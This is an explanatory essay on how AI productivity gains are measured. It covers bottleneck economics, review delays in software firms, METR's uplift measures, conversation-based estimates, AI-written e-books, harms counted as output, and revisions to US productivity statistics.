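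The theorem fails for large changes because they alter the shares. Suppose drafting takes up half of a firm's time, and each unit of output requires a fixed amount of it. The first 1% improvement in drafting speed adds about 0.5% to output. Once drafting is ten times as fast, it takes up one eleventh of the time, and a further 1% improvement adds about 0.09%.

The reverse happens when something essential gets worse. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) extended the theorem to large changes, which almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Oil is hard to replace, so its share of spending grows as it becomes scarce, and each further loss does more damage. Baqaee and Farhi also calculate that the growing share of slowly improving "bottleneck" industries reduced American total factor productivity growth by 20 percentage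 points between 1948 and 2014.

### One task twice as fast, another half as fast

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for two tasks. It spends 20 hours on each and completes one unit of work an hour. A new tool then doubles the team's speed on task A and halves it on task B. Since each task has half the costs, Hulten's theorem predicts no change in output:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$$

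The actual result depends on the production function, the formula that relates output to the amount of work done on each task. If the team now spends $x$ hours on task A, it completes $2x$ units of A and $(40-x)/2$ units of B.

If output needs both tasks in fixed proportion, such as one unit of writing and one of checking for each report, the smaller amount sets the limit. The team does best when the two amounts are equal:

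$$2x = \frac{40-x}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 8$$

It produces 16 reports instead of 20, a fall of 20%. The earlier sum of hours gives the same answer, because the original 20 reports would now take 10 hours of writing and 40 of checking.

A Cobb-Douglas function multiplies the amounts together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance. With two equally important tasks, output is the square root of the product, so 10% more of either task raises output by about 5%. With the tool, output is

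$$\sqrt{2x \times \frac{40-x}{2}} = \sqrt{x(40-x)}$$

The doubling and the halving cancel, so the formula is the same as before the tool arrived. The best split is still 20 hours each, and output is still 20.

If either task can fully replace the other, as with two ways of finding customers, output is the sum of what the team produces in each task. The team used to produce 40 units however it split its time. Now it can spend all 40 hours on task A and produce 80, so output doubles.

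| How the tasks combine | Best hours on the faster task | Change in output | Change if everyone stays where they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportion | 8 | −20% | −50% |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal importance | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Either replaces the other | 40 | +100% | +25% |

When the tasks can replace each other, the team should drop the one the tool has slowed down, as with the selective use described in earlier sections. But if output needs both tasks, the team should shift most of its time to the slower one. In that case, a manager who sees the tool as a way to do more of what it does well would move people to the wrong task.

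The theorem's prediction is exact only for the Cobb-Douglas team. *Productivity propagation with networks transformation* (2019) finds the same contrast between whole economies, where productivity changes add up linearly under Cobb-Douglas but not under fixed proportions. With changes of only 1% in each direction, the fixed-proportion team would lose just 0.01%, so the theorem works well for that team. But the team with interchangeable tasks would still gain 1% by switching to the better task. *Supply Chain Disruptions* rules out this case by requiring that no alternative technology can make the same good at the same price.

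Most pairs of tasks fall somewhere between these cases. Economists describe them by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. It is 0 for fixed proportions, 1 for Cobb-Douglas and infinite for perfect replacements. In the example, the tool multiplies output by

$$\left(\frac{2^{\sigma-1} + 2^{1-\sigma}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

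With an elasticity of 0.25, output falls by about 16%. With an elasticity of 2, it rises by 25%.

### Code and review in 718 firms

Software development is close to the fixed-proportion case wherever somebody has to review each change before customers get it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of the work. If the share is 30% and AI doubles the speed of that part, a firm that can move its engineers freely to the rest of the work will produce 18% more. If writing and testing code took no time at all, the firm would still produce only 43% more.

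If only a few people may approve code changes, engineers can't move to approval work. When those few are already fully occupied, faster coding adds nothing to the firm's output. Approval is then a bottleneck, a step that limits total output however fast the other steps become.

The largest study of this problem inside firms is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses records from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track their engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events, including code changes, calendar entries and progress on assigned tasks, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

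The firms adopted AI at different times. Chen and Stratton compared how each firm changed after adoption with how firms that adopted later or not at all changed over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected all the firms equally, but it assumes that adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way as the others. They argue that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption much more at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to how fast the firms are growing. That is plausible, but a firm that buys AI early may also be changing in other ways.

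They distinguished assistants, which suggest code while an engineer types or answer questions in a chat, from agents.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (larger changes submitted for review) | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

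For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished output. Firms might have been completing bigger tasks rather than more of them, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

Firms may also have used the gain to employ fewer people instead of producing more software. Total employment didn't fall by more than 2.9%. But the estimate for engineers is much less precise and allows a fall of up to 13.8%, so some of the gain could have gone into employing fewer engineers.

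After firms adopted agents, review changed much more than output did. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, on the French site Developpez.com, puts the increase in review time at 49%. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, adds that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. This suggests that reviewers were getting worse drafts.

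Stricter approval rules could explain part of the increase. One engineer told the economists that their employer began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. When a firm adds a rule like this because of AI's mistakes, the extra approval work is still a loss from using AI.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, using data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that agents now raise lines of code by 44% and completed tasks by 13.7%, an effect of borderline significance. The August version had narrowly ruled out an increase in completed tasks this large, so agents may well have begun to raise output. But completed tasks still rose less than a third as much as lines of code.

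### When a gain at one step causes a loss at the next

In the 40-hour week, the gain on drafting didn't cause the loss on judgement problems, so the worker could keep the gain and avoid the loss. In a software firm, the extra code causes the extra reviewing, so a manager who bans agents to stop the reviewing also loses the code. Engineers who keep using agents can reduce the reviewing through their choice of tasks only if they submit less code or code that is easier to check.

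The gains and losses also fall on different people, as in the earlier example of the overlong report. One junior engineer in the study worked on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague had time to look at the junior's work about once a week. AI could save the junior engineer time while giving the senior engineer more to read.

A longer wait for review doesn't by itself mean that less work gets finished. Suppose reviewers can handle 20 changes a week and 15 arrive. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and review times vary randomly, a change spends an average of

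$$\frac{1}{20-15} = 0.2 \text{ weeks}$$

in review, or one working day. If 23% more changes arrive, the average rises to just over three working days. Yet reviewers still get through all of them, so the firm finishes 23% more changes a week.

Rework is more damaging. Suppose reviewers used to send back one submission in five and now send back two in five. The average change now needs 1.67 reviews instead of 1.25. With 23% more changes, the number of reviews needed rises by 64%. If reviewers have no time to spare and nobody joins them, they will finish a quarter fewer changes than before the agents arrived, even though the tool makes every programmer faster.

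Chen and Stratton didn't find such a fall, perhaps because firms responded much as the fixed-proportion team should. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that firms put 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found an even larger gap between gains in coding and gains in finished software among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, multiplied lines of code by 17.3, but commits by only 2.8, pull requests by 2.5 and releases by 1.3.

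From this pattern they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If coding and review were equally important in the two-task example, instant coding would multiply output by about 2.5 at this elasticity, compared with 2 under fixed proportions. At any elasticity below 1, improving one step alone can raise output only by a limited amount.

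The estimate is based on complementary human work explaining the whole pattern, which may overstate its role. AI can write longer code for the same feature, and some releases contain more features than others. Quartz (2026) also points out that code may take weeks or months to ship, and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. Jellyfish, writing about an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, suggested that engineers might be spending their saved time on testing and tidying old code, or that firms were using AI mainly for low-risk maintenance. These explanations could account for some of the missing output, but they don't explain why reviewers started asking for so many more changes.

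### Getting more work through review

If review is the bottleneck, a firm can raise output by adding reviewers, sending them better code, or making each review quicker. Buying a better coding agent helps only if its code needs less checking.

Adding reviewers is hard. Woodruff reports that 82.8% of reviews in the November data came from people who already knew the code, and a new employee may need months to learn it. AI reviewers are easier to add, and 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, but humans still did most of the reviewing.

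*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026, submissions per developer were 2.09 times their early 2025 level. The firm's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

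The firm filled most of the gap with automation. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Humans also looked less closely, as the share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Those measures would miss a serious outage, or code that becomes hard to maintain after two years. The result is encouraging, but ten months is a short time for problems to surface in code that nobody read.

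The study also can't show how much of the growth came from automating review, because that change reached everyone at about the same time. In He and colleagues' main estimate, developers' own use of AI raised their output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase may or may not have come from AI. Unlike Chen and Stratton, the researchers had no records of completed tasks, so the doubling is in code changes, which are an imperfect measure of useful software.

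Jellyfish reports a similar pattern among its own engineers. Those who used an AI reviewer called Bugbot submitted about twice as many pull requests, but their median pull request took 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5 hours for other engineers. Jellyfish attributes the delay to people having more changes to attend to, which would fit the queueing example. The engineers who chose the tool may already have differed from the rest.

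Woodruff warns that a firm can shorten its approval times either by understanding changes faster or by approving them without understanding them, and that a manager watching only approval times would see no difference. The temptation to skip checking is strong. In Chen and Stratton's November simulation, as Woodruff describes it, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. These are model projections, not forecasts reliable enough for budgeting, but the size of the gap makes sense if coding and review can't easily replace each other.

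Speeding up one bottleneck usually exposes another. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* cites Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, who said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, but verification, review and security did.

Firms may therefore have to redesign the whole process rather than repair one step at a time. Executives who spoke to Peck for *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (2026) thought they might need entirely new workflows to capture the gains. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, compares this with electrification. In older factories, belts connected the machines to a large central engine. Electricity brought its biggest gains only after manufacturers learned to reorganise production around it.

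Newer parts of a business may be easier to adapt. At the firm He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code collections created since 2022. The estimated increase in older collections was 12%, which was not statistically significant. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so the researchers couldn't tell whether age caused the difference.

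## What a productivity measure counts and leaves out

When a tool doubles a team's speed on one task and halves it on another, the effect on output depends on how well one task can replace the other. The average of the two changes also depends on which of the usual averaging methods a researcher uses.

### Three averages of the same two changes

Suppose two tasks used to take an hour each. With an AI assistant, one takes half an hour and the other takes two hours.

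| Quantity averaged | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25 | 25% more time |
| Speed, in tasks per hour | (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 | 25% more speed |
| Logarithm of speed | (ln 2 + ln 0.5) / 2 = 0 | No change |

The right average depends on how a worker's tasks combine. A worker who has to do both tasks now needs two and a half hours instead of two, so they get 20% less done per hour. A worker who spends an hour on each task, and values both kinds equally, finishes two and a half tasks instead of two. Averaging logarithms suits tasks that combine as they did for the Cobb-Douglas team. A vendor who averaged speeds would find that the tool makes work 25% faster, while a critic who averaged times would find that tasks take 25% longer.

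The result also depends on whether the researcher starts from the work people do with AI or the work they did before they had it. In an example from METR, someone spends four hours a day coding with AI, at four times their usual speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 20 hours, so they seem to be 2.5 times as productive. But suppose they also spent four hours a day coding before they had AI. The same code now takes one hour and the eight-hour day shrinks to five, so they are only 1.6 times as productive, even though AI speeds up coding by the same amount in both calculations.

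### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In May 2026 METR used this distinction to define three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity. Uplift on old tasks is the time a person's pre-AI workload took without AI, divided by the time it would take with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work the person chooses once AI is available. Uplift in value compares the value of what the person produces with and without AI, choosing their own tasks in both cases.

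METR's example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day. She produces four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't change the time for a document. She still spends half her day on each type of work, so she now produces four documents and eight code changes.

With AI, her old work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%. Her new work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%. To calculate the uplift in value, METR assumes that her output is worth the square root of the product of documents and code changes, which rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

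In a second example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the three measures differ much more than in the first.

| Measure | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

If AI makes code changes $k$ times as fast and she always gives them half of her day, the three factors are

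$$\frac{2k}{1+k} \;\le\; \sqrt{k} \;\le\; \frac{1+k}{2}$$

These factors match the three averages of time, logarithms and speed in the opening example. The first factor never reaches 2, however large $k$ becomes, because her old documents still take four hours. The last has no upper limit. When $k$ is 30, the factors are 1.9, 5.5 and 15.5, so a very large reported speed-up can coincide with a much smaller gain.

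The ordering does not depend on the square root. With AI, the engineer could do her old day's work in six hours, so in eight hours she could do a third more of everything. If she chooses a different mix, it must be worth at least as much to her, so the uplift in value is at least 33%. Without AI, she could have done two thirds of her new day's work in eight hours. She chose four of each instead, so that must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new day's work, and the uplift in value is at most 50%. Economists use the same argument to put limits on changes in the cost of living, with prices in place of hours.

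The argument holds only if the engineer knows how fast she is at each task, wants the same things before and after, and chooses the best mix available. A third more of everything must also be worth a third more. If her team can only use four code changes a day, any beyond that add little, and her uplift in value can be lower than either of the other measures.

Mistaken beliefs can reverse the order. Suppose the engineer from the first example thinks AI speeds up code changes, when each one actually takes two hours with it. Her old work would take 12 hours with AI, a factor of 0.67. Because she believes AI is faster, she moves two hours a day from documents to code changes and produces two documents and three code changes. That work would have taken five hours without AI, a factor of 0.63, and its value is 0.61 times what it was before. Developers in METR's first trial also wrongly believed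 that AI sped them up, though they don't seem to have changed which tasks they did. METR adds that people may also choose tasks to learn a tool, and that there is no natural rule for where one task ends and the next begins.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The gap between speed and value is widest when AI turns a very long task into a short one. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it has modest value and a person does it only because AI has made it quick. For example, an academic might spend four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours of work, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.9.

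The academic presumably thinks the website is worth at least four hours of ordinary work, or they wouldn't have built it. It is presumably worth less than 120 hours, or they would have built it without AI. The uplift in value is therefore between 1 and 3.9. Narrowing that range would require someone to judge what the website is worth, which more precise timing can't establish.

METR estimated from transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code that seven people were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks in the transcripts. But when one of them reviewed eight of their own code changes, about 47% of the estimated time without AI came from work they would not otherwise have done. The person with the largest apparent time saving ran more than two main agents at a time on average. They may have found a much better way of working, or they may have been producing more things they didn't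 need.

### An estimate from 100,000 conversations

In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory tried to estimate productivity gains across the American economy from individual conversations. Claude read 100,000 anonymised chats and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took the user with AI. By Claude's estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI saved about 80% of that time.

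They then matched the chats to O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks in each American occupation. Claude also estimated the share of time people in each job spend on each task. Tamkin and McCrory took the logarithm of the speed-up for each task, weighted it by the wages employers pay for that work, and counted tasks that never appeared in the chats as zero. They calculated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year if the whole economy adopted the models of late 2025 over ten years.

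METR gives a simplified version. People regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages, and an 80% saving makes those tasks five times as fast, so the gain is

$$0.11 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.18$$

or about 19% in total. The choice of average matters a great deal here. If people went on doing exactly the same work, a fivefold speed-up on 11% of their hours would cut total hours by 8.8% and raise output per hour by only about 10%. If the 11% were instead a share of the hours people work once they have AI, the uplift on new tasks would be 44%. Averaging logarithms gives a figure in between, which is a reasonable default when nobody knows how easily one task can replace another.

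METR's main objection is that the speed-ups and the weights cover different work. The weights come from O*NET, whose entries cover broad groups of tasks, while the speed-ups come from the particular jobs people chose to bring to Claude. Suppose a translator spends two hours a week on simple paragraphs, which go five times as fast with Claude, and eight on contracts, where Claude doesn't help. The translator saves 1.6 hours. A researcher who sees only the chats about simple paragraphs, and applies their speed-up to all ten hours of work under the O*NET entry, will estimate a saving of eight.

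The problem gets worse if the translator takes on a larger number of simple paragraphs because they are now so quick to translate. The number of chats about them grows, but the share of the week spent on translation may not change at all. METR concludes that with enough of this substitution, even an enormous speed-up in the observed chats could bring almost no gain in value.

The measure also leaves out time spent outside the chat, as Anthropic acknowledges. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude and then another 18 minutes of checking and tidying, the saving falls from 80% to 60%. The speed-up halves, from 5 to 2.5, and its contribution to the total falls by 43%. Claude's estimates of task length are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks, they had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual completion times, though developers who knew the projects did only slightly better, at 0.50.

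Anthropic's follow-up in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) allowed for differences in how easily tasks can replace one another. But METR points out that it still assumed the same speed-up for everything within an O*NET task. According to a vendor's blog post, Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, Anthropic also cut its estimate from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year after allowing for tasks that Claude doesn't do reliably.

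The original figure was probably too high for the models it described. But it isn't an upper limit on what AI will do, because Tamkin and McCrory deliberately assumed that models would stop improving, and models have improved a lot since.

### What workers report about speed and value

METR tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers. The median answers were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value. The survey asked about value in three ways: how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them; and what fraction of their work's value would have remained without AI.

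The first and third questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say that half of its value would have remained. But the answers differed noticeably, so the range from 1.4 to 2 reflects difficulty with the question as well as real differences between people.

The survey found a larger gain in speed than in value, as METR's theory predicts. In the example where code changes become five times as fast, the engineer's uplift is 3 on new tasks and about 2.2 in value, not far from the survey's medians. METR had expected a larger gap because it thought many people were using AI for jobs like the academic's website.

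That agreement doesn't make either number correct, because people could overstate both gains by the same factor. Respondents also estimated from memory that their gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025, and guessed that it would be 2.5 times in March 2027. The steady rise therefore reflects what people believe about AI's progress more than the progress itself.

As a check, METR asked people what they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary, which suggests that they value the tools highly. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to rely on Claude to estimate respondents' salaries, and because an employee who produces twice as much with AI may see little of the benefit, since most of it goes to the employer.

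Researchers again have to choose an average when they summarise such answers. If three people report gains of 1, 2 and 10 times, the mean is 4.3, the geometric mean (the average of the logarithms, converted back) is 2.7 and the median is 2. METR used medians, which limit the influence of a few very high answers, but says it isn't obvious which summary is best. It mainly wants to know how much faster AI research is going as a whole, which no average of individual answers can show.

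### More code changes, more failed builds

Counting what people finish avoids some of the problems with self-reports, but it is a good measure of productivity only if the average item is worth as much as before. Suppose a tool helps programmers complete 26% more code changes, but the average change is worth 21% less. The total value of their work is then about the same.

The 26% comes from a 2025 paper. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave some developers earlier access than others to GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested code as they typed. The figure estimates the gain in completed changes among developers who took up the tool because they were offered it, with a 95% interval from about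 6% to 46%. The estimates for the individual companies ranged from 18% to 54% and were even less certain.

Cui and colleagues also counted builds, in which a developer has the computer turn code into a working program. Only Microsoft and Accenture had this data. Across the two companies, builds rose by 38% and the share that succeeded fell by about 5.5%, though that fall could easily be chance. The fall was statistically significant only at Accenture, where builds rose by 92% and their success rate fell by 17%.

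Before the trial, about half of the builds at Accenture succeeded. If the two estimates apply evenly to all builds, the number of successful builds rose by nearly 60% and the number of failed builds more than doubled. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and running the code to see whether it worked. Whether that is worse depends on the consequences of a failed build. A build that fails in ten seconds is a quick way to find a mistake, and the success rate can fall without the finished software getting worse. But someone who works by trial and error may understand the code less well and leave more problems for later.

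At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a change rose by about 10%, and Cui and colleagues found no sign that quality fell. But approval is only an indirect measure of quality, and graders had given the consultants with GPT-4 higher marks even for wrong answers.

The trials therefore don't establish that Copilot made code worse, but they do show how much its apparent effect depends on the measure. In the Accenture trial, builds rose by 92% and their success rate fell by 17%, but neither figure measures how much useful software the firm produced. Completed code changes rose by 18% and smaller saved changes fell by 4%, though both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

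### Three times as many books

The opposite error is possible in the market for books, where average quality falls but people may still be better off. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied e-books on Amazon, where monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. In a sample of over 50,000 titles, detection software found AI-written text in almost none of the books from before 2023 and in more than half of those from 2025.

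Reimers and Waldfogel measure a book's quality mainly by how many readers have rated it, which is close to measuring popularity. By that measure, the average new book got worse, and books with AI text also had lower star ratings. A publisher counting titles would say productivity had tripled, while a critic looking at average quality would say AI had damaged literature.

Readers care about the books they choose, not the average of everything on sale. In a simple version of the model Reimers and Waldfogel use, what readers gain from the books available is proportional to

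$$\ln\!\left(1 + \sum_j e^{\delta_j}\right)$$

where $\delta_j$ is how much a typical reader values book $j$. Every book adds something positive to the sum. An unreadable one adds almost nothing and takes nothing away, so a flood of bad books can drag down the average while leaving readers slightly better off.

NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) estimates that books with AI text raised consumer surplus (what readers would have been willing to pay, minus what they paid) by less than 1% in 2023, more than 3% in 2024 and about 7% in 2025. It also separates the effect of quantity from that of quality. If the number of books had stayed the same as before AI but average quality had fallen to its 2023–25 level, readers' surplus would have fallen by 13%. With the actual increase from 3.6 million releases to 6.7 million, it rose by about 5%.

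Most of the fall in average quality came from a change in who was writing. Authors whose earlier books had sold poorly, and people who had never published, were more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap between AI and human books remained. Suppose 100 books have 50 readers each, and newcomers publish 200 more with five readers each. The average falls from 50 to 20, although no author has got worse and people read 1,000 more copies.

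The size of the readers' gain is uncertain. In the January 2026 version, Reimers and Waldfogel thought AI could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. The newest version, retitled to refer to "usage" instead of "quality", describes the gain as modest. The formula also leaves out the time readers spend searching, so it can't show a loss from having more bad books to sort through. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) predicts a modest social gain if people can easily ignore the bad books. That condition seems plausible for someone who follows favourite authors or reads reviews, but less so for someone who searches Amazon for a travel guide and has to work out which of 40 new ones a person researched.

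Readers can also gain while other authors lose. Krass describes a study that concluded that AI books took revenue and top sales ranks from human-written ones through sheer volume. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before these tools arrived have released more books since, but this doesn't show that each book earns as much. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI raised quality and variety in a market for images while crowding out pictures made without it. A measure that covers only authors' earnings or only readers' surplus would leave out the effect on the other group.

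Sales figures leave out most of what users gain from AI. *What is Generative AI Worth?* surveyed American adults in July 2025 and March 2026 on how much they would need to be paid to give up AI tools. The mean rose from $98 a month to $124.50. Multiplying the later figure by 115 million adult users gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, well above what the industry earned in the United States. The median, however, was only $11.40 a month. A small number of people value AI very highly and account for most of the total.

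### Gains at other people's expense

A low-quality book mostly wastes its author's time, but other uses of AI benefit the user and leave everyone else worse off. A measure based on revenue can count these uses as progress.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calls these "bad new tasks". Examples include manipulative advertising, addictive social media and malicious computer attacks. Acemoglu uses an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, with college students who used TikTok or Instagram, to show how such a product can make money while doing harm.

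The students wanted $59 a month to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 a month to have everyone they knew leave TikTok along with them, and $10 for Instagram. Each student uses the app because the others do, and would prefer that none of them had it. A company that charged each user what the app is worth to them while their friends are on it could collect an average of $53 a month. Compared with a world where nobody had the app, the average user would be $19 worse off.

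The harm is then 19/53, or about 36 cents for every dollar of revenue. Acemoglu takes social media and digital advertising revenue to be worth 1.64% of American GDP, adds 0.28% for computer security and a third of that again for the attackers' own spending, and arrives at about 2%. If AI created new business of that size and kind, GDP would appear to rise by 2%, while people would be worse off by

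$$0.02 \times 0.36 = 0.0072$$

or 0.72% of GDP. (The paper's introduction gives this figure correctly, but a later passage misprints it as 0.072%.)

The mechanism is sound because GDP adds up what people pay for things, so it rises when they pay to avoid being left out or to protect themselves from a danger that the same technology created. The 0.72% estimate has much weaker support. It extends what college students felt about two apps to all digital advertising, including search advertisements that help people find a plumber, and Acemoglu calls the numbers "merely suggestive". Advertising is also largely a cost to the firms that buy it, which national accountants subtract, so a dollar of advertising revenue adds less than a dollar to GDP.

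Critics dispute the comparison with social media. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) argues that people more likely use an AI image generator because they enjoy it than only because their friends use it. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or the bad new tasks to outweigh the good ones. Both are fair objections to the number, but they don't address the narrower point that revenue doesn't show whether a product helps its users or traps them, so someone has to find that out separately.

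Fraud is different, because the profit may never enter the statistics. Suppose a swindler uses AI to write convincing messages and takes $100,000 from pensioners. The swindler profits from using AI, but the fraud only transfers money without producing anything, and the swindler is unlikely to report the income. Official statistics may therefore record no gain. Acemoglu's 2% mixes the two cases, since the security firms' sales are recorded and the attackers' spending mostly isn't, but the attackers account for less than a twentieth of the total.

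The costs of fraud committed with AI often show up in the accounts of people who had no part in using it. If a bank hires 50 people to check suspicious payments and handles the same number of payments as before, its output per hour falls, while the company that sells it detection software has higher sales. An economist who compares firms that use AI with firms that don't could then find a benefit where none exists, because fraud by some AI users has lowered the productivity of the firms that don't use it.

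## What national productivity figures can show about AI

When one firm uses AI to take customers from another, a national productivity figure includes both firms, while a study of AI users alone can count the winner's gain and miss the loser's loss. But the national figure also includes everything else that happened in the economy that year, and AI's contribution so far has probably been smaller than the corrections that statisticians routinely make to the total.

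### Output, hours and capital

To calculate labour productivity, statisticians divide an index of output by an index of hours worked. For the third quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), first estimated that American output had grown by 5.4% and hours by 0.5%. Labour productivity had therefore grown by

$$\frac{1.054}{1.005} - 1 \approx 4.9\%$$

These annualised rates show how much output per hour would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. The rise in those three months was about 1.2%. Annualising turns an error of 0.25 percentage points in the quarter's output growth into an error of about one point in the headline rate.

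Total factor productivity takes another step, because statisticians also subtract the contribution of capital. Leaving out changes in workers' skills, the calculation is

$$g_A = g_{Y/H} - s_K \, g_{K/H}$$

where $g_{Y/H}$ is the growth of output per hour, $g_{K/H}$ is the growth of capital per hour, $s_K$ is capital's share of income, and $g_A$ is the growth of total factor productivity. Suppose output per hour grows by 2.1%, capital per hour grows by 3%, and capital earns 40% of income. Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of the growth, which economists call capital deepening, and total factor productivity for the other 0.9. Because total factor productivity is whatever remains, any error in measuring output, hours or capital ends up in it.

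AI can raise either capital deepening or total factor productivity. If a bank buys servers to run its own model and its clerks then process more loans an hour, much of the gain counts as capital deepening. If the clerks find a better way to use servers the bank already owns, the gain counts as total factor productivity. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), warns that AI's gains may be counted in the wrong category. They may also be spread across the many industries that buy AI as an input.

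The US national accounts have no line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) had to estimate its effect indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their baseline model, AI is associated with higher productivity, but the result depends on assumptions about timing.

### Corrections larger than the effect

American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% during the quarter, but only 0.3% in manufacturing.

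Quarterly rates like these are usually revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its rate for the third quarter of 2025 from 4.9% to 5.2%. It cut the fourth-quarter rate from 2.8% to 1.8%, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*, and the rate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%, according to Quartz (2026). Newsroom America reported a second-quarter rate of 1.4% in August, which had been raised to 2.1% by November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The average size of these four revisions was about 0.6 percentage points.

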